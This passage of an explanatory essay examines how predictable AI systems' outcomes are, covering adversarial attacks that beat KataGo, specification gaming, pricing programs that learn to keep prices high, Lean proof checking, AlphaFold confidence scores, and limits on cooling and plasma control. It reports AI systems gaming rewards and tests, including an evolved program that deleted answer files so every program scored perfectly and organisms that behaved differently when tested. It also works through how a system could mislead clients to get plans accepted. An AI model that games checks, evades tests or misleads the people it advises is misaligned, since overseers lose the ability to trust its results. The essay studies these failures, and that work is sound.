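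| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program still lost a large share of its games to an opponent that plays Go badly. The rows do not rank the defences fairly, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found an entirely different attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo. It won 91% of games when KataGo followed 512 lines per move.

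The defences did make attacks take more computing. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing that went into the program from the arms race, beat it in 81% of games at 512 lines per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little computing, and the program from the arms race rarely lost to earlier adversaries. But its training covered only the attacks already seen. The variants look much alike to a person, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them, which the much stronger program failed to do despite a great deal of practice.

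This problem should have been easy to fix in Go, because an attacker can only place stones or pass and the program's average play is far above human level. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect it to be harder to fix in settings without these advantages. That seems likely, though they also say that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

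A recent match shows how much a forecast also depends on ordinary conditions such as handicaps and thinking time. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two. According to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game involved no fierce fighting, so Shin probably did not use the known weakness.

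At the start of that game, the handicap gave Shin a 99% chance of winning on paper. He had started the first game with the same handicap and lost. If 99% had been his real chance in each game, he would have had only about a 3% chance of losing at least one of three. The figure is more likely the chance of winning if both sides played like a strong program, rather than Shin's chance against one.

### High scores that nobody wanted

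KataGo's objective was to win, which is also what its users want. In other experiments, the system succeeded on the measure its designers had chosen, as they had predicted, but in a way they did not want. This is called specification gaming.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, a program trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back.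 It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

Before training, predicting that the program would get a high score seemed the same as predicting that it would finish the race. It got a high score but did not finish.

DeepMind (2020) points out that rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best, unless they take a particular mathematical form. In that form, the designer gives each place on the course a value, which is higher nearer the finish, and the reward for each move is the value of the new place minus the value of the old one. A boat that circles then gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat was rewarded for hitting three more targets on every lap of the lagoon.

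Researchers can miss the problem for some time while the score is rising. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, most of them told by the researchers involved. In one, Jakob Foerster and colleagues were training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, so the team thought training was going as planned. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where the agents controlled them. The game's built-in program, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over the units. In another experiment from the same project, the researchers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy, and the agents let enemy units recover their shields in order to damage them again.

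Training a system on human judgments does not always produce the intended behavior. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to pick up objects by having people watch video clips and choose the better attempt. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

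### Evolution as a loophole finder

Digital evolution uses genetic algorithms, like the one that built a makeshift radio instead of an oscillator, and produces the same effect even though nothing in it resembles a player. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers to describe times this method had surprised them, and published 32 of the 90 submissions.

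Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In a later experiment, Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and some scored well by being tall. He changed the measure to the height reached by the part of the body that started lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better by toppling head first and swinging their feet into the air.

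Automated systems can also exploit loopholes in software tests. One system repaired faulty programs by evolving new versions and counting how many tests each one passed. Asked to fix a program that sorted numbers, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, after which it and all the others received perfect scores.

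In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a ship. He expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded the force as zero. On a real ship, that force could have killed the pilot.

The case most relevant to narrow systems comes from a 1997 university course in which students' programs played each other at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to place a mark extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. The program could only name squares. An unforeseen move by Deep Blue could at worst lose the game, because the people and machines that received it could handle any legal move. Restricting a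 system's actions limits the harm only when everything that receives those actions can handle all of them.

These collections contain a few dozen stories from decades of work. They show that such results happen in many kinds of system, but not how often, because researchers chose the stories for being surprising and left out experiments that worked as intended.

### Sellers that learn not to compete

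In the boat race, the score was a poor substitute for what the designers wanted. A pricing program is a harder case because its objective, profit, is what its owner wants.

Economists call prices supracompetitive if they are above the level that competition would produce. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that independent pricing programs might learn to charge such prices emerged around 2015, and a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues made it a subject of heated discussion. That study simulated sellers who repeatedly compete on price, each using a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the results.

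The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of these prices depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe about each other.

A simple calculation shows how high prices can last without any agreement. Suppose that two sellers each earn 6 a week if they compete and 9 if both keep prices high. A seller who undercuts the other earns 12 for one week, and after that both earn 6. If a seller values next week's profit at a fraction d of this week's, then

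keeping the price high is worth 9 / (1 − d)

undercutting is worth 12 + 6d / (1 − d)

and the high price is better whenever d is more than one half. With d at 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 180 and undercutting 126. A program does not have to understand any of this. If it tries undercutting and its rival responds by cutting prices too, its estimates will gradually favour the high price.

By the same calculation, the arrangement can break down if a seller has d at 0.3, because undercutting is then worth about 14.6 and keeping the high price only 12.9. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports this effect in a model of pricing by language models, where high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience. It also notes that earlier studies usually assumed identical or nearly identical sellers in highly simplified markets. The simulations are therefore good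 evidence that programs can learn to keep prices high, but much weaker evidence that they do so in real shops, where sellers differ in many ways.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish and colleagues, found that sellers run by language models could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues consider theirs the first experimental study of this behaviour. In a different simulated market, which *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, firms run by language models with lasting memory divided the goods between them and specialised without messaging each other. This matters in practice because Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic ticket prices.

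A seller may correctly forecast that such a program will raise profits, but those profits come at customers' expense. Inspecting the program's prices one at a time would not reveal the harm, because each is an ordinary price that a seller is free to charge. The harm comes from a pattern across many prices and at least two sellers.

### Why a forecast of success does not limit harm

Suppose people correctly predict that a system will achieve its goal 99% of the time, and 5% of its successful plans do some harm. The chance that a run succeeds and does harm is 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%. Failed runs may also do harm, which could raise the total to as much as 5.95%. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful result is more than 99%.

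Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% slightly increases the minimum chance of harm, from 4.95% to just under 5%. The forecast limits the chance of harm only if the definition of success excludes every harmful result. A 99% chance of success then means at most a 1% chance of harm. The definition of success in chess meets this condition, but the one in Wiener's bottle factory did not.

Yampolskiy makes a related argument that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are "completely undesirable and unsafe". Even if this is true, systems do not pick their paths at random, so the share of unsafe paths among those a particular system chooses can be much lower or much higher than the share among all paths.

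Suppose that 5% of the possible plans for a task are harmful. Harmless plans are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. Harmful plans are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 110, because they can include harmful shortcuts. A system that picks a plan at random picks a harmful one 5% of the time. If it draws ten plans at random and takes the one with the highest score, that plan is harmful about 9% of the time. With a hundred plans the chance is 39%, and with a thousand it is 99%. Only about one plan in 220 scores above 100, but all of those are harmful, and a system that draws a thousand plans will almost certainly find one.

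Searching harder can also make a system safer. If harmful plans lose points and so score at most 90, the best of a hundred plans is harmful less than one time in 20,000. A racing program that lost points whenever its boat caught fire would learn to avoid fire. The effect of stronger optimisation therefore depends on whether harm raises or lowers the score.

In many of the collected cases, the unwanted solution scored higher than the intended one. Circling the lagoon scored 20% higher than finishing the race, and the toppling creatures scored almost ten times as high as the jumping ones. Digital evolution designed a lens system that was twice as good as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A score far above what anyone forecast can therefore be a warning sign. Feldt found the fault in his landing simulator because the results were suspiciously good.

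This also means that people cannot estimate the risk from a strong system by watching a weaker one. In the example, someone testing a system that compares ten plans would find harm in 9% of runs, but could not tell from this that a system comparing a thousand would cause harm in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the average score would rise steadily, as forecast.

### Is the objective to blame?

One could argue that these failures have little to do with unpredictability. The boat did what its score rewarded, and a better score would have produced a better racer. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in which physicists used digital evolution to look for stable arrangements of carbon atoms. The winning arrangement put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the team that ran it asked why the physicists' model had not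 caught that case. On this view, KataGo's losses are a fault of testing, since its ratings came from opponents who were all trying to play well.

Digital evolution is not more intelligent than the people who use it, so Vinge's Principle does not explain its surprising results. Most of these faults were also obvious to anyone who looked at the results, which is a good reason to check a system's output before using it.

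But finding the fault in advance is harder than the reply implies. To see that the CoastRunners score was a bad objective, the researchers would have had to think of circling the lagoon or something like it. If designers could foresee which actions would score highest, they would notice most loopholes before they ran the system. Because they can't, flaws already in the objective stay hidden until the system finds them, and a stronger system may find flaws that a weaker one missed.

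Fixing the first flaw often reveals another. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Dharna and colleagues say the designer is not necessarily to blame, because experienced developers expect most objectives to have loopholes. They recommend distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Similarly, in Go, each better test and successful defence was followed by a new attack.

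Tests can fail too. Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the simulation at every mutation, measured the new organism's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed any that had become faster. Speeds later rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received inputs that appeared only in the test. Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some still passed. He succeeded by comparing each organism's copying speed with that of its ancestors while the simulation ran. The organisms did not intend to deceive him. They evolved this way because the test removed only those whose faster copying it detected.

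The reply fits pricing worst, because the objective contains no mistake for the owner to correct. The program earns the profit the owner asked for, and the people it harms had no part in choosing the objective. Someone else, such as a competition authority, would have to add their interests to the objective or forbid certain results. To forbid a pattern of prices, the authority would have to describe it precisely enough for a program to avoid it, and a profit-maximising program would then search for the most profitable pattern that the description leaves out.

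## Deployed narrow systems whose outputs are not foreseen

Engineers and scientists already use many systems whose individual outputs they cannot foresee. If they can check an output before relying on it, they don't need to predict it. If checking takes too long, they can rely on the system's test results or its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A system that has to act before anyone can check its output needs limits on what it can do.

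### Checking the output

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a version in the language Lean a day later. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation, and anyone who could have predicted that equation would have been close to proving the conjecture themselves.

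Lean can check a proof that nobody foresaw. Its kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. This is far easier than finding the proof, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than completing it, and it makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI published both versions, so anyone can repeat the check.

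People find AI proofs much harder to judge without a machine check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof and published its attempts. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". The company at first thought its solution to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

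Experts are willing to trust a proof before they understand it if it has a Lean version. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had been interested in a problem about quantum games since 2016, when he proved a weaker version of the result he wanted. OpenAI's system later proved the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but says he will need some time to digest it. About a month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress.

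Yuen's experience suggests that people are not very good at predicting outcomes in mathematics either. They cannot foresee the steps of a proof, and often cannot foresee whether a system will find one. This matters less than it would in a chess match, because a failed attempt uses only computing time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of results on 6 October 2026, reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. People need to rely on only one forecast, that a theorem Lean accepts is true as stated.

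### What people still have to check

Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as stated, so people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone asks a system to prove or disprove it but forgets the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept the disproof. This is specification gaming, even though the checker works correctly. A formula copied from a textbook may also mean something different in Lean, because in its standard library 1 divided by 0 equals 0, and so does 3 minus 5 when the numbers are natural numbers.

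Lean's documentation describes a tool called Comparator for cases in which a proof's author might be trying to cheat, such as prize competitions and proofs written by unaligned AI. A person first writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the proof's author then submits a second file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful comparison guarantees that the second file proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel, assuming the kernel has no relevant bugs. A cautious user can add a second, separately written kernel, so that a false proof would have to get past both.

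The tool cannot tell whether the challenge file means what its author intended, so people have to check that, along with every definition the file imports. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, users discussing doubtful proofs suggest pointing out changed theorem statements and extra axioms. An extra axiom can assume what the proof was meant to show. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, also covers whether Lean is checking the proof at all, since a project can compile without including the file that contains it.

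Reading the formal statements is still much less work than reading the proofs. For an OpenAI release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader had to compare twelve formal statements with their intended meaning instead of working through 249 pages. When the article was written, only AI agents had reviewed the statements. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to the system, while the company's staff, who helped formalise the proofs, take responsibility for their correctness.

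A formally checked theorem can also be correct but weaker than the result in the paper it accompanies. On 26 October 2026, together with the local smoothing proof, OpenAI released a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in which a program has to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Roughly, it is the claim that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's paper gives a method that takes about 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n) steps, leaving out constants. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the theorem checked in Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n.

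Either version disproves the hypothesis, because both exponents grow more slowly than n. But for a puzzle with a million variables, the exponent checked in Lean is about 2.6 times as large as the one in the paper, so Lean has not verified the speed the paper claims.

The same gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match the ordinary sphere in the finer sense that calculus requires. The proof checker Lean accepted a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains, but the computer check covers only that one.

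Checking a proof also does not explain it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its papers "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Other mathematicians have started doing this unasked. OpenAI's early October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which are certain exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians spent the following weeks posting simpler and simpler versions, most of them with AI help. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally does not read AI papers directly, but asks an AI system for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself.

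Someone who understands a three-page proof has a better chance of guessing which other problems the same method will solve. A long proof that the proof checker Lean has accepted is at least as certain, but the check doesn't help predict where else the method will work.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A predicted protein structure is harder to check than a proof. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Hassabis reports that DeepMind has used it to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, and that more than 3 million researchers use the database of predictions. Experimenters have determined only a small fraction of these structures, so users need another way to tell which predictions to trust.

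AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT, which estimates how accurate its prediction would prove to be if the true structure were found. To calculate the actual accuracy score, researchers measure the distances between the residue and its neighbours within 15 ångströms in the true structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). They find the share of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. If the prediction gets 40% of the distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 70% to within 1, 90% to within 2 and all of them to within 4, the accuracy score is 75. AlphaFold learned to estimate these scores from proteins whose structures were already known.

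*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy with the true scores for 10,795 protein chains newer than anything in the training data. On average the estimates were almost exactly right, with an estimate of 90 corresponding to a true score of about 88.6 on the best-fit line. The correlation was 0.76, so the estimates accounted for a little under 60% of the variation in accuracy. They are therefore more reliable for a large group of predictions than for any single one.

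AlphaFold's predictions can also be wrong where its confidence scores are highest. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions directly with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. In the highest-scoring parts, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about one part in ten was too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. A chemist who relies on one of those parts may spend months designing a molecule to fit a pocket that has a different shape in the real protein.

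*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) found that about 58% of the residues in human proteins had confidence scores above 70, the usual threshold for a confident prediction, and 36% scored above 90. Many of the lowest-scoring stretches probably have no fixed shape, so users know not to rely on the predicted structure where the score is below 50.

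Users also have to know that AlphaFold's residue scores don't measure confidence in how the parts of a protein are positioned relative to each other. Some proteins consist of two rigid parts joined by a flexible link. AlphaFold can predict the shape of each part correctly, and score above 90 for both, while their relative position remains uncertain. It provides a separate estimate of that uncertainty, and anyone who looks only at the residue scores will miss it.

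KataGo's estimate of its own chances was badly wrong against an opponent trained to beat it. Natural proteins are an easier case for AlphaFold, because nobody has chosen them to mislead it. Invented proteins may be harder when designers generate thousands and keep the ones that a prediction program rates highest, because that selection will include proteins the program is wrong about as well as good designs.

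### Testing a batch of designs

OpenAI's November 2026 protein designs give some idea of how often this kind of selection succeeds. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, an immune-system protein called IL-7Rα, it first proposed how a designed protein might fit against the target, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

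The company Onava made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35 of them (10.9%), according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). All 322 had been selected as promising, yet 287 showed no binding. A prediction that a particular design would bind would have been wrong about nine times out of ten, but at least one success in the batch would have been almost certain. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, 26 designs would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one success.

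The average hides large differences between targets, however. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rates ranged from 28% to less than 2%. At the lowest rate, a laboratory would need to test about 190 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, so a forecast based on the average would be far too optimistic for a hard target.

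OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets, but the evidence for TrkA is a single design. Laboratory tests sometimes detect binding that is not there. If they did so for 1% of non-binding designs, testing 64 such designs would produce at least one apparent success about 47% of the time. Repeating the test on the TrkA design would settle whether it binds. One positive laboratory result is often not enough, unlike one proof accepted by Lean's kernel, which practically never accepts an invalid proof.

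The model succeeded much more often when it started from something that already worked. Onava tested 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 70% bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 66% still bound. This is expected, since a small change to a working design leaves less room for error, and probably less room for surprise, than a new design.

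RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but on different targets, so the comparison with GPT-6.2 is loose. Laboratories can work with either rate. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) notes that current methods need only tens of designs for many targets. His project at Anthropic gave an AI agent a single written protocol that did not specify a binding site, a starting structure or a sequence for any target. The people running such a project decide what counts as success and leave nearly every other choice to the system.

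A failed design wastes the money spent making and testing it. A design that binds to its target may still stick to other proteins, break down in the body, have no useful effect or be unsafe. Researchers can measure binding within weeks, but they need years to learn whether a design is safe and helps patients.

### Chip layouts that engineers could not explain

Radio chips contain metal patterns that guide and filter signals. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a coil or a ring, and adjust its dimensions. Karahan, Liu and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, instead divided the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict the electrical behaviour of any such pattern (*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, *Nature Communications*,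 2024). A search program then looked for a pattern with the behaviour they wanted.

The network made this practical because it evaluates a pattern far faster than a full physical simulation does. The whole process takes minutes. The resulting layouts look almost random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that people could not really understand them, though the layouts could outperform conventional ones. The group had several designs manufactured, including complete amplifier circuits, and measured their performance.

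An engineer using this method predicts the chip's behaviour without being able to explain its layout. The engineer can test that prediction with a full simulation before manufacture and with measurements on the chip afterwards. The simulation takes some computing time but usually reveals the network's errors. An error that the simulation shares will appear only in the finished chip, after the manufacturer has been paid.

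Sengupta acknowledged that some of the system's arrangements were faulty and that human designers still had to correct them, but Princeton's announcement did not include the number of faulty designs. The published chips show that the method can produce good designs nobody would have drawn, but engineers cannot use them to estimate how likely the next design is to work. That estimate would require a report of every design the system proposed, as OpenAI and Onava provided for the 322 proteins they tested.

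### Limiting the actions: data-centre cooling

In 2016 DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres and left the decision to human operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018 DeepMind announced that a new version was adjusting the equipment itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

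Every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks forecast how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system looks for the combination with the lowest forecast energy use that stays within its safety limits. The networks also estimate how uncertain each forecast is, and the system rejects settings with very uncertain forecasts, even if the predicted savings are large.

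Next, the system checks the chosen settings against limits written by the data centre's operators. It sends the settings to the building, where the local control equipment checks them against its own limits before applying them. If the system still breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can also switch the system off at any time, which returns the cooling to the ordinary rules that ran it before.

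The operators only have to predict that any settings within their limits will be safe, not which settings the AI system will choose, and that is a judgement about the equipment rather than the AI system. The neural networks forecast energy use, and if the forecasts are wrong, the data centre wastes some electricity for a few minutes until the next readings arrive.

According to DeepMind, the system saved about 12% of the cooling energy at first and about 30% after several months. One operator was surprised that it learned to take advantage of winter weather by making the water colder than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. DeepMind had kept the limits narrow at first, giving up some possible savings for safety.

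*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial of a similar system in ordinary buildings at two sites, with measured savings of about 9% and 13%. These smaller figures suggest that 30% would be a poor forecast for the next building, but they do not mean that the 2018 figure was wrong, because the baselines and equipment were different.

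Limits of this kind work only if they cover the ways things can go wrong. Suppose operators allow a chiller to be either on or off. A system could switch it every five minutes without breaking that limit, and the chiller might wear out years early. The problem would be the pattern of individually acceptable settings, and competition authorities face the same difficulty with pricing programs. Engineers can at least limit how often a chiller may switch, because the ways chillers fail are well known.

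### Limiting the actions: plasma control

In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for research on nuclear fusion, magnetic fields hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas, in place. Without constant correction, the plasma drifts into the wall and the experiment ends. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that a neural network could make these corrections on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, and in that time the network issues about 2,000 sets of commands.

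The researchers therefore had to do nearly all their checking beforehand. They trained the network in a physical simulator and rewarded it for keeping the plasma close to a chosen shape and electric current. A simulated run ended with a penalty if it crossed certain limits, including those on the coil currents. They also trained the network to avoid conditions that the simulator was known to model badly. During the real experiments, a conventional controller started the plasma and handed over to the network at a set time.

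The network had never been trained on the real machine, yet in one of the main tests it kept the plasma's edge within about 0.65 centimetres of its target on average and the current within about 0.6%. It also held shapes that are difficult to control by conventional methods, including two separate plasmas at once. The researchers had used the simulator to predict the shape but had not tried to predict the voltages.

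When a forecast like this is wrong, the plasma may hit the wall. TCV is a research machine whose plasmas last a few seconds at most, and researchers can usually prepare another plasma the same day. The plasma in a full-size power plant would contain far more energy, and suddenly losing control of it could damage the reactor. The Lausanne results are good evidence that a network trained in a simulator can control a real plasma, but much weaker evidence that it would be acceptable to let one do so where a single failure is very expensive.

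One way to gain time is to predict the failure. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. A tearing instability is a break in the magnetic field that lets the plasma escape. One neural network estimated the chance of an instability up to about 300 milliseconds ahead, and a second adjusted the heating power and the plasma's shape to keep that chance below a threshold. The warning is too short for a person to use, but long enough for the machine to respond several times. This works only if the first network recognises the danger, because nothing else prompts the second to act.

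### Missing failures and late results

The organisations that built these systems also supplied most of the figures about them, and they had no obligation to publish their failures. DeepMind's 2018 announcement gives the energy savings but not how often the safeguards intervened, which would have been more useful for judging safety. OpenAI's October release reported how many mathematical problems its model had attempted. Without such a number, a reader who sees only the successes will overestimate how often the system succeeds.

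Even a complete record with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that fails 3% of the time will get through 100 independent trials without a failure about once in 21 attempts, so a clean record of that length rules out a 3% failure rate with only about 95% confidence. Getting the same assurance about a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. A tokamak cannot run nearly that many. A data centre can reach that number in a few months if each five-minute decision counts as a trial, but those decisions are not independent, because they depend on the same weather and equipment.

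Checks also work badly when harm takes a long time to appear. A data centre's energy meter responds within minutes, but a worn pump may take years to fail. Until then, the system would look successful by the measure its owners watch, and they would have no reason to change its limits. With plasma, the harm happens before anyone can look at the result, so engineers must write every limit in advance. If they and their simulator both leave out a danger, it will do its damage before anyone notices it.

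## Narrow services compared with general agents

DeepMind could let a program run Google's cooling equipment without predicting the settings it would choose because the operators had limited what it could do. Eric Drexler's case for AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) relies on similar limits. He argues that a large enough collection of services could do any task, including building new services, so nobody would need to build a general agent.

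### Opaque systems with known limits

Drexler expects neural networks to remain hard to understand from the inside, but he argues that people can still know a lot about what a system can do because they control what goes into it. A system cannot use information it never received. For example, nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. Drexler expects the edges of a system's skills to be fuzzy, but he thinks skills far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent".

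Drexler also thinks that stronger optimisation tightens these limits. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, a fast, efficient translation program will never plan a route for a car, because its engineers will strip out whatever does not help it translate. Many people who worry about AI expect the opposite, that stronger optimisation will produce stranger and more harmful plans. Drexler's claim requires that the task be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the system lose points for the resources it uses and for its side effects. His argument does not apply when harmful plans score higher than harmless ones, as they did in the boat race.

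Engineers can also shape what a system learns by giving it tools. If a design program can call an efficient physics simulator during training, Drexler expects it not to develop its own, so engineers can see whenever it uses physics. They could also monitor requests to other services. A system that organises food production may reasonably use a service for preparing food, but a request to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

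None of this would let anyone predict a system's individual choices. A superhuman translator would often pick a phrase its users would not have thought of. Drexler claims only that the program will produce a translation and will use limited time and resources to do so.

Drexler's most demanding example is engineering design. Clients describe what they want in conversation, and the system turns this into a specification, generates possible designs, simulates and scores them, and proposes some. People then decide whether to build one. The danger is that the system could learn to write proposals that people accept rather than proposals that work. To address this, he proposes scoring advice by how well it would turn out if the client followed it, regardless of how likely the client is to follow it.

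Suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance if described honestly. Plan B is worth 8, but a misleading description raises its chance of acceptance to 90%. A system scored on average results would prefer B, because B's expected value is 7.2 and A's is 5. If the system were instead scored on what each plan is worth once adopted, it would prefer A and gain nothing from misleading anyone.

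### Can services do the work of a general agent?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the theory with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Many tasks do not split neatly into separate services. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another that writes essays. Ngo accepts systems made of parts but objects to requiring that people understand what each part does, because people may not be smart enough to choose the best parts. Without that requirement,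 he points out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

Drexler could reply that large projects are already divided among specialists. In his example of biomedical research, different people develop techniques, run experiments, allocate money, review proposals and treat patients. But each of those people has general abilities, including the ability to notice when the division of labour is not working. The example shows that general agents can divide up a task, but not that narrow systems could do the parts.

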